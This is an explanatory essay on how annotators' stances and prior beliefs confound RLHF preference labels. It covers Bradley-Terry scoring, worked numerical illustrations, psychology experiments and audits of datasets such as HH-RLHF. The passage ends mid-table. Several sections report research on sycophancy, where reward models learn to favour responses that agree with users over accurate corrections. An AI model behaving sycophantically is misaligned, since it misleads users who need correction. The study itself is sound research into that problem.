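# Annotator bias and stance confounds in human preference data for reward models

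## What a preference label records and how stance can distort it

Companies that build chat assistants first train a language model to predict text, then train it to produce responses that people want. The second aim is hard to express as a formula, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a stand-in for the loss function that nobody can write. Developers show a person, called the annotator, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The record of that choice is a preference label. A reward model learns from a large set of labels to give any response a numerical score, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

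An annotator who compares two answers about rent control may pick the clearer one, the one with better evidence, or the one whose conclusion she already believed. The label is the same in each case. Developers usually want it to reflect the quality of the response, which includes accuracy, clarity, supporting evidence and relevance, though studies differ in which of these they count. On a disputed question, the label may also reflect whether the annotator agrees with the answer, and a reward model has no direct way to separate agreement from quality.

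### From choices to scores

Preference labels come in several formats. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, shows an early Anthropic interface whose eight-point scale had no neutral midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, allowed ties. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses at once. Most developers then reduce these labels to pairs of responses, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

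Reducing a judgment to a preference label discards the annotator's reasons, if the interface ever asked for them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One annotator puts medical accuracy first, another wants the assistant to refer the user to a doctor, and a third cares most about not frightening the user. They choose different responses, each based on a defensible principle, but the dataset records only their choices.

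To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 0.5 gives it 62%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator will choose A. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so only differences in score have meaning.

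Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It minimizes this loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair adds little to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one (0.13 for a margin of 2) and much more if it scores the chosen response well below (2.13 for a margin of -2). Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss, which raises the scores of responses with the features that annotators tended to choose.

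The score in the Bradley-Terry model reflects whatever makes annotators choose a response, though accounts of the model often call it a latent "quality", including Buyl and colleagues and the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). The formula has no term for the annotator, so tone, length, an agreeable conclusion and a correct argument all contribute to the same score.

Developers put that number to use in two main ways. In reinforcement learning they adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started from. If π₀ is the starting model and π the new one, the aim is to maximize

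E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses lies from the old one. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β·r(x, y)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β means a stronger pull towards high scores. The other use, best-of-N selection, needs no further training of the language model: it generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one on top. Either way, too much optimization eventually harms the objective that the reward model stands in for, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found, and it can enlarge a tilt towards agreement that the labels contained, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

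### Stance confounds, noise and two kinds of agreement

A text's stance is the position it takes on a disputed question. A stance confound occurs when someone mistakes the effect of agreement or disagreement with that position for an effect of quality. For example, annotators might choose a response because they like its conclusion, and the developer might then read its high score as a sign that it is accurate and well argued.

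Random noise also makes labels unreliable, but its effect differs from that of stance. An annotator may lose concentration, or find two answers nearly equal and pick one arbitrarily, and might choose the other on another day. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both these lapses and the annotator's opinions as "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. The paper considers the case where hidden context adds a random amount to the value an annotator puts on each response, and these amounts are independent and have the same distribution for every response. It shows that, under a mild further condition, the learned scores then rank the responses by their average value, even though the noise can change individual labels. A stance effect violates the assumption that the distribution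 is the same for every response, because it depends on what the response claims.

Agreement takes two forms: user agreement, where a response matches the view the user expressed in the prompt, and annotator agreement, where it matches the annotator's own view, whether or not the prompt expresses it. Shapira and colleagues use the example of a user who writes that climate change is a hoax. An annotator who knows this is false may still choose the response that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or more supportive. Another may choose the same response because they sincerely believe the claim. A neutral prompt such as "Should cities cap rents?" expresses no view, but an annotator with firm opinions on rents can still favour the response that matches her own.

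A reward for agreeing with the user can directly encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or good judgment call for correction. A reward for agreeing with the annotator can also contribute to sycophancy when annotators share the user's mistake. It also gives one side of a dispute higher scores, which does damage even when no user has said anything mistaken.

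The two forms are hardest to separate when users label responses to their own prompts, because the user and the annotator are then the same person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such labels produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent annotators. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar find another problem with this setup. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. Expertise therefore affects both which texts are compared and which one wins, which makes it a confounder in the strict causal sense. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would prevent an annotator's expertise from affecting which texts they compare.

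Random assignment makes the observed win rate a fair estimate of how often this group of annotators would choose A over B, but it does not remove a stance confound. Annotators see a response's stance and quality in the same text, so the win rate does not show how much each contributed to their choice.

### An illustration with an 80/20 pool

In a hypothetical example, response A argues the pro side of a question. Response B takes no side and is better by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An annotator's utility for a response, the value she puts on it, is its quality plus 1 if she agrees with its stance or minus 1 if she disagrees. This stance term applies only to A. Eighty percent of the annotators are pro and 20% are con.

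| Annotators | Share of pool | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 80% | +1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 62.2% |
| Con | 20% | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 18.2% |

Over the whole pool, A wins 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.182 = 53% of the time. The reward model, trained only on the pooled choices, gives A a lead of about 0.14, the logarithm of the odds 0.534/0.466. On quality alone, A trails by 0.5 and would win 38% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the worse response higher.

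Every annotator in this pool gives full weight to quality, and even pro annotators choose B in nearly four cases out of ten. The order reverses because of the pool's composition. With these utilities, A takes the lead once pro annotators make up more than about 72% of the pool. In an evenly divided pool, B would win 60% of the time and correctly rank first, though the estimated gap would be 0.4 instead of 0.5. If both responses argued the pro side equally firmly, the stance term would cancel for every annotator, and A would win 38% of the time on quality alone.

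### Why a larger sample does not help

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them, which reduces noise. With 100 independent labels on this pair, A's share of wins would typically fall within ten percentage points of 53.4%, so B could come out ahead by luck. With 10,000 labels, the share would typically fall within about one point. But it would still converge on 53.4% rather than 38%, so a larger sample from the same pool would make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

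*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result behind this for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. In that case, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. This is because, at the minimum, the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for each response equals its average win rate in the population, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher score. With only two responses, the one that wins more than half the time ranks first. Annotators' opinions help determine these win rates, so they are part of what the estimate converges to. Under the same idealization, Shapira and colleagues find that the bias toward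 agreeing with users remains even without sampling error.

The illustration also shows a stance effect failing the condition for harmless noise. The stance term is always zero for B but averages +0.6 for A across the pool, because the pro annotators outnumber the others. Adding annotators in the same 80/20 proportion doesn't change either average.

The distortion gets worse when developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, as many do, according to Halpern and colleagues. With a large enough panel from this pool, the majority would almost always choose A, so a 53 to 47 split would appear in the training data as near-unanimity.

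A routine test would not expose the problem either. A reward model that puts A first agrees with 53% of new labels from the same pool, while one that puts B first agrees with only 47%, so the usual measure of accuracy favours the mistaken model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who supplied its training labels. A model can do well on such an evaluation by fitting those people's judgments, even if their judgments fail to capture what matters.

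The pooled choices do not show whether a stance effect is present. A pool of annotators with no opinions on the topic would also produce a 53.4% win rate for A if A were better by 0.14. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of annotator behind them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not in general determine the average utility of each response. Separating the two explanations requires data other than more labels of the same kind, such as a record of what each annotator believes or comparisons between responses that take the same stance.

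### Whether stance belongs in the label

The analysis so far assumes that the label should identify B as the higher-quality response, which not everyone would accept. If the annotators' opinions count as part of what a response is worth to them, A is the better response for this pool, because its average utility is A's quality plus 0.6, while B's is A's quality plus 0.5. In that case the labels correctly reflect what these annotators prefer, even though they mislead about quality.

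Halpern and colleagues give reasons to take this second reading seriously. They note that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable observers of a single truth and their disagreements as noise. But people from different backgrounds and cultures disagree about how an assistant should behave, and fitting a reward model to their labels settles those disagreements, in effect by vote, whether or not the developers intended it. A developer who removes stance from the labels also settles them, in favour of whatever the developer considers neutral. Taking no side is a choice too, and some annotators may reject it on principle.

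The clearest version of this reading is the authority model in Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). In this model, annotators act as a "mini-legislature" for the wider population, and their choices bind the developer because of who they are, whether or not those choices are correct by some outside standard. Coyne recommends the model for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. On such questions, the developer is asking for the annotators' values, so correcting for them would defeat the purpose.

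The argument for calling stance a confound starts with labels that are meant to record something other than the annotator's own preference. When an annotator judges whether a medication dosage is correct, her label is supposed to be evidence about a fact, and her wish that the answer were true is not evidence. Much the same is true when she judges whether an argument supports its conclusion. In other projects, the annotators stand in for the designers. The InstructGPT researchers, as Coyne recounts, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their hiring criteria was that an applicant agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. An annotator on such a project who rewards her own side is not applying the standard she was hired to apply. Stance can also harm users, because a reward model that has learned the majority's stance will give a lower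 score to a careful argument for the minority position, and a person who asks for help with that argument will get worse help.

I find the appeal to people's values weaker than it first looks when the labels come from an ordinary pool of paid annotators.

According to Coyne, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and few preference datasets use such a sample. If 80% of the pool is pro because of where the developer recruited, A wins because of recruitment, and even someone who regards stance as a legitimate signal has grounds to object to that result.

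Pooled choices can also misrepresent the values they are meant to reflect, because they record which response each person prefers but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out because the users who find it mildly annoying outnumber those who seriously need it. The same problem arises in the 80/20 illustration if the share of pro annotators is changed to fall within a narrow range. At 74%, A wins 51% of the comparisons even though its average utility is slightly lower than B's.

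Whether an annotator's stance is a legitimate part of the label or a confound depends on what the reward model is for. If its scores are used to decide whether an assistant should take sides on abortion, the annotators' stances are part of the answer, and the developer should explain whom the annotators represent. If its scores are used to pick the better-reasoned of two essays on abortion, stance is a confound, even when the annotators hold their views sincerely. Many assistants need both kinds of judgment. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining labels, but concedes that someone must still decide how much each dimension counts.

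Developers seldom make the purpose of labelling clear to annotators. InstructGPT annotators had instructions to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne observes that an annotator could take this as a request to apply company policy, her own sense of those words or the community's. A dataset collected under such instructions can mix judgments of value with judgments of quality, and the labels don't distinguish the two.

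## How stance, topic and prior belief enter the labels

Clearer instructions would help, but they would probably not keep annotators' opinions out of their labels. In psychology experiments since the 1970s, people judging evidence on questions where they had already taken sides have given ratings that follow their opinions, even when asked to put those opinions aside. Most of these experiments asked people to rate single arguments or studies, not to choose between two chatbot responses. The results make a stance confound in preference labels likely, but they don't show how large it is.

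Opinions can also affect which topics an annotator labels. Some labels may not reflect a settled opinion, and annotators who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction.

### How prior belief changes the judgment of evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment, which tested whether people accept evidence that supports their views at face value and look for flaws in other evidence. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half opposed. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with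 which conclusion. After reading the methods and some criticisms of them, participants rated how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got nearly the same gaps between the two studies.

| Average rating of how well the study was done | Proponents, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Proponents, replication | Opponents, replication |
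|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. The gaps are large enough that the mix of raters determines which study looks better. If 80% of the raters had been like the 1979 proponents, the deterrence study would have led by 2.1 points on average. With 80% opponents, the same study would have trailed by 0.8.

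Lord and colleagues also claimed that reading mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart, but that claim has held up much less well. It relied on participants' own reports of how their attitudes had changed. In four later studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and they also found polarization in reported attitude change on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarization. They add that the original design had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against capital punishment, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs, but not often.

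The dispute over polarization matters little for preference labels, because a label records how the annotator evaluated a response, and biased evaluation is the finding that replicates. Guess and Coppock point out that people can rate a study poorly and still shift their beliefs towards its conclusion. An annotator could learn something from a response and still mark it as the worse one.

### Why instructions and expertise may not be enough

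Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a mechanism for the low ratings. An argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If it conflicts with them, the reader searches her memory for objections, and any she finds lower her rating. She doesn't do this search when the argument fits her beliefs, so she is more likely to miss its weaknesses.

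Researchers gave 54 University of Michigan undergraduates 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. The students had stated their opinions on these issues four to six weeks earlier. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death, and its counterpart was that it should be kept because an executed person cannot commit another crime. The researchers told the students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and reminded them that agreeing with a conclusion is different from finding the argument strong.

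The full sample rated the arguments on the two sides about equally strong, at 3.53 and 3.57 on a seven-point scale. But on five of the seven issues, people with firm views rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as the ones they agreed with. On those five issues, they also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with and, when they later listed their thoughts, produced more refutations of the conclusions they opposed. The other two issues showed no significant difference. Participants with moderate views also tended to favor their own side on all 14 arguments, but only four of those correlations were statistically significant.

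The experiment had no group without the instruction, so it can't show whether the reminder reduced the effect. But the effect persisted despite a plain and repeated reminder, so adding a line to the annotation guidelines may not be enough to deal with stance.

Hiring more knowledgeable annotators may not reduce this bias either. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 participants. People again rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and the bias was greater among those who knew more about politics and cared more about the issue. This fits the mechanism, since well-informed readers can recall more objections.

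A low rating need not reflect bias, because someone who knows the gun-control debate may have weighed a familiar argument years ago and rejected it for good reasons. To address this problem, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, used less charged and less familiar issues: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard and standardized testing. The 3,001 participants, recruited online, read a neutral description of one issue, chose a side, and rated up to 16 reasons from 1 to 9. They also reported how much they had known about the issue and whether they had considered each reason before.

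Participants still rated the reasons for their own side more favourably after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge and the novelty of each reason. A stance effect therefore doesn't seem to require a famous controversy or a long-held conviction. However, participants had to choose a side shortly before they rated the reasons, which may have made them more inclined to defend it. Annotators normally compare responses without declaring a position first, so the result may not fully apply to them. A project that surveys its annotators' opinions should probably do so well before or after the labelling, because a survey just beforehand could enlarge the effect it is meant to measure.

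The closest evidence from annotation work concerns toxicity labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews that literature and cites research by Sap and colleagues showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. Toxicity labels, like preference labels, come from ordinary annotation projects, but they classify one text at a time. How much prior belief affects a choice between two responses therefore still has to be inferred from related tasks.

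### When annotators choose the topic

In all the experiments on argument ratings, the researchers decided what participants would read. Chatbot users who label responses to their own prompts decide that for themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose medical experts both ask for jargon and enjoy it, state what goes wrong in the language of causal inference. Imagine that each annotator has a fixed choice in store for every comparison she might be shown, and write L(x; y, y′) for her choice between responses y and y′ to prompt x. She labels only a few of these comparisons. The labels are a fair guide to the rest if

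L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′)

where X, Y and Y′ are the prompt and responses she actually sees. In other words, knowing which comparison a person received should reveal nothing about what she tends to prefer. The condition concerns who judges a text, whatever the text contains. It fails when some trait C of the user, such as her profession or her politics, influences both the prompts she writes and the responses she likes.

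A pool of annotators whose stances are balanced overall can therefore be unbalanced on every topic. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are tenants who favour rent control and half are landlords who oppose it. Tenants write 80% of the prompts about repairs, and landlords write 80% of the prompts about evictions. Each topic then has an 80/20 split, in opposite directions. In the earlier illustration, an even split gave the right ranking and an 80/20 split gave the wrong one, so a developer who recruited equal numbers of each group could still get distorted rankings on both topics.

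If the dataset records the trait, the developer can estimate preferences separately for each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that this also requires overlap, which means that people in every group must have some chance of labelling every kind of comparison. If no tenant writes about evictions, the data contain no tenants' judgements of answers on that topic, and a reward model can only extrapolate from the topics tenants do raise.

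A lack of variety in the responses causes a similar problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of professional topics, which tend to draw formal answers, so it is hard to tell from the labels whether annotators prefer formality or are responding to something else about work-related prompts. The same would happen with stance if a language model nearly always took the same side on a question, because annotators would have few chances to choose the other side.

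HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, has this structure by design. One part is labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the two parts contain noticeably different prompts, so the type of prompt perfectly matches the standard the labeller applies. The project's organisers created that match, so it isn't evidence about whether annotators' beliefs lead them to particular topics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't provide that evidence either, because they study confounding by varying the match artificially, not by observing users. Anyone with a dataset that records both annotators' views and their prompts could test for this directly by checking whether people on different sides of an issue write about different things.

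### Labels without a settled opinion

An annotator may also have no opinion on the topic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether their labels reflect genuine preferences before considering how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

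Annotators' responses can be sorted into four types. A non-attitude is an answer given only because the task requires one. A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever the wording or context brings to mind. A measurement artifact results from a flawed task or a misreading of it. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, reflects the annotator's fairly stable values or tastes.

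To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks, each of which repeats a measurement under conditions that should make no difference:

- Temporal consistency compares an annotator's ratings of the same item on different occasions.
- Framing consistency compares her ratings of items that mean the same thing in different words.
- Order consistency tests whether her preference changes with the order of presentation.
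- Cross-item consistency tests whether she takes the same position on different items that involve the same value.

They applied the first of these to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In 136 (20%) of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the same person gave scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt and response were exactly the same. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

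The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this largely follows from their definitions, which separate the two types by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

A test of framing used PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. For prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical wording of much the same request.

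In PluriHarms, annotators who showed more of such inconsistency rated prompts as less harmful, so its effect would not average out as random error mostly would. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the results section 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

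Part of the pattern could also come from the scale. A person who rates every dangerous prompt between 95 and 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. The link between consistency and severity may therefore be weaker evidence of whose judgment is sound than the filtering result suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and the 18.6% figure applies to ratings of prompts, not choices between responses.

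These checks detect unstable labels, but a stance confound can be stable. An annotator who always rewards her own side will pass repeat, rewording and order tests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for annotators who interpret "helpful" differently from one another but apply their own interpretations consistently. Filtering for consistency might even increase the share of committed partisans in the pool. In PluriHarms, ideological and demographic variables explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so there is no sign that a filter would favour one side there. Developers who filter should still compare the opinions of the annotators they keep with those of the annotators they remove.

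### Conditions that annotators share

Opinions differ between people, but the same person may also judge differently in different circumstances. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain, such as long exposure to distressing material, could lead annotators to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They call the annotator's mood, attention and self-control during the work her state. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the pooled probability becomes

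p = p₀ + f · δ

where p₀ is the probability without strain. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes a 53% win for the validating response, and an ideal Bradley-Terry fit gives it a lead of about 0.12. The shift persists however many labels the developer collects.

Annotators who share a vendor, a region or a schedule may also make correlated judgments. If each annotator gives one label, and labels within each group of n annotators have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent labels is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the paper's example, groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 reduce 1,000 labels to the equivalent of 48. Correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes any estimate of that shift far less certain.

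The same formula applies to opinions that annotators share because a vendor recruited them in one place. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 independent labels estimated the win rate to within about one percentage point. If those labels came from groups of 200 with the same correlation, the margin of error would be about four and a half points. Checking how often annotators agree would not reveal this problem, since people who lean the same way agree more.

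All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from annotators, and they say the correlation has not been measured in preference annotation. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They establish only that, if strain shifts choices in a consistent direction, the shift will reach the reward model.

The proposed audit examines the outputs of language models instead of the labels. It would sample responses to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure features such as how early a response validates the user and how often it does so compared with suggesting a next step. A planned pilot would compare versions of the open model Tulu 3 from three successive stages of training. According to the proposal, even a positive result would not show that annotators' state was the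 cause, because the versions also differ in their training data and objectives. The most direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for validating responses grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires either individual labelling histories, which developers keep private, or an experiment that deliberately puts annotators under stress, which would need ethical review.

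### Agreement with the user

More direct evidence comes from preference labels and concerns agreement with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Reward models learn from this kind of label, so there is no need to infer the effect from essays and invented studies.

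The finding does not show whether annotators chose agreeable responses out of kindness or because they shared the user's view. If shared views explain the preference, it should weaken or reverse when annotators disagree with the user, whereas a preference based on kindness should persist. Testing this requires each annotator's own opinion as well as their labels, but many preference datasets do not reliably record even which annotator gave which label.

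## Measuring stance effects in an existing preference dataset

A dataset that omits annotators' opinions can still show whether annotators favoured responses that agreed with the user, because users often reveal their views in the prompt. An audit compares the chosen responses with the rejected ones, then asks whether agreement itself explains the choices or merely accompanies something else, such as being correct. It has six steps:

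1. Draw a random sample of pairs and keep those in which the user states or implies a view. Record how many pairs this removes, since the results will not apply to them.
2. Have a grader, either a person or a language model, label each response's stance, how far it agrees with the user, and other features that could explain the choice, such as accuracy, confidence and length. The grader should not see which response won.
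3. Let the grader answer that two responses do not differ on a feature, and keep these ties in the results.
4. Fit a model that predicts the annotator's choice from all the features at once.
5. Label whether the user's claim is valid, and repeat the analysis separately for claims that deserve agreement and claims that don't.
6. Repeat the labelling with a second grader. Compare the labels pair by pair as well as the overall result, because two graders can reach the same total while disagreeing about many of the pairs.

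Two large studies cover most of these steps between them, though neither covers every one.

### User agreement in HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large analysis in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They drew 15,000 random pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on features such as truthfulness, politeness and how well supported the response was, with the option of answering that the two were similar. The researchers describe 23 features in the main text but list 24 questions in the appendix. One question covers agreement with views the user stated and another covers agreement with views the user implied. The researchers report the combined effect of these two.

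They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie. The weight αᵢ measures how much that feature matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference written as a sum over features, so each weight adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of choosing A.

The Bayesian regression began with a prior distribution for each weight and updated it on the labels. The prior was a Laplace distribution, sharply peaked at zero, with a scale of 0.01. It puts 95% of its probability on weights between −0.03 and 0.03, which would move a 50/50 choice by less than one percentage point, so any larger effect must come from the labels. The prior also pulls the estimates towards zero, so the reported effects may be slightly too small.

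On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted the annotator's choice 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Each feature had a modest effect. The largest effects moved the chance of being chosen by about six points, from 50% to 56%, a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but agreeing with the user could make up for being less accurate.

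Sharma and colleagues checked how much these estimates depended on the data and the list of features. They refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the pairs each time, and then with individual features removed. Agreement with the user remained among the strongest predictors throughout, though in some versions an authoritative tone predicted the choice better.

The result is harder to interpret because the agreement questions are about which response better matches the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and preferences include ordinary requests. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner, a response that suggests lentils matches that preference better than one that suggests chicken, and annotators should favor it. The six-point effect may therefore combine doing what the user asked with endorsing what the user believes, and only the second might be sycophancy.

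### Convincing errors against corrections

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which one response was deliberately wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and half written by GPT-4 and then checked. In each prompt, a user stated one of the misconceptions and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other argued for the misconception. To make the second response as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

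Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair, for 1,330 judgments in all. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. A misconception's difficulty was the probability that the language model Claude 2 assigned to it being true. The easiest group included the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the belief that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was also less reliable on harder misconceptions, scoring the false response higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

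This stress test used unusually persuasive falsehoods, so it does not show how often annotators prefer errors in ordinary preference data, or that they wanted to please the user. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers designed the test to see whether independent readers could tell good arguments for truths from good arguments for falsehoods. Some crowdworkers may have shared the misconception and chosen the response that agreed with them. Others may have had no opinion and found the false argument better written. Asking them beforehand whether they believed each claim would have helped separate these cases.

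### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

An assistant should agree with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun, so a preference for agreement is a problem only where agreement is unwarranted. Auditors who count every match with the user's views cannot tell whether annotators rewarded flattery or accuracy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built their audit around this distinction. They call unwarranted agreement "inappropriate" and count only that as sycophancy. A language-model grader first gives each of the user's claims one of seven validity labels: valid, partially valid, invalid (the Great Wall of China is visible from space), unsupported (turmeric cures arthritis), contested (remote work is more productive), religious or value-based, or unverifiable (my boss yelled at me today).

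The grader then scores each response's agreeability on a seven-step scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutrality (3), omission of relevant concerns (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). Separately, it uses the validity label and the type of response to flag inappropriate agreement, where a response fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction.

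Warmth complicates this measurement, because a response can acknowledge a user's feelings without accepting their conclusion. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in personal advice, compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT*'s validation measure counts any acknowledgment of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. The extra validation may therefore reflect a preference for kindness, which a developer may well want to keep.

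### How ties change the size of the effect

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, already contained pairs of responses. In the third, Community Alignment, annotators from five countries had chosen among four responses at a time, so the researchers split each choice into comparisons between the chosen response and the others.

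Their main measure is the gap between two probabilities:

Gap = P(chosen response is more agreeable) − P(chosen response is less agreeable)

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen response more agreeable | Tied | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap (points) | Wins for the more agreeable response, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
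| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

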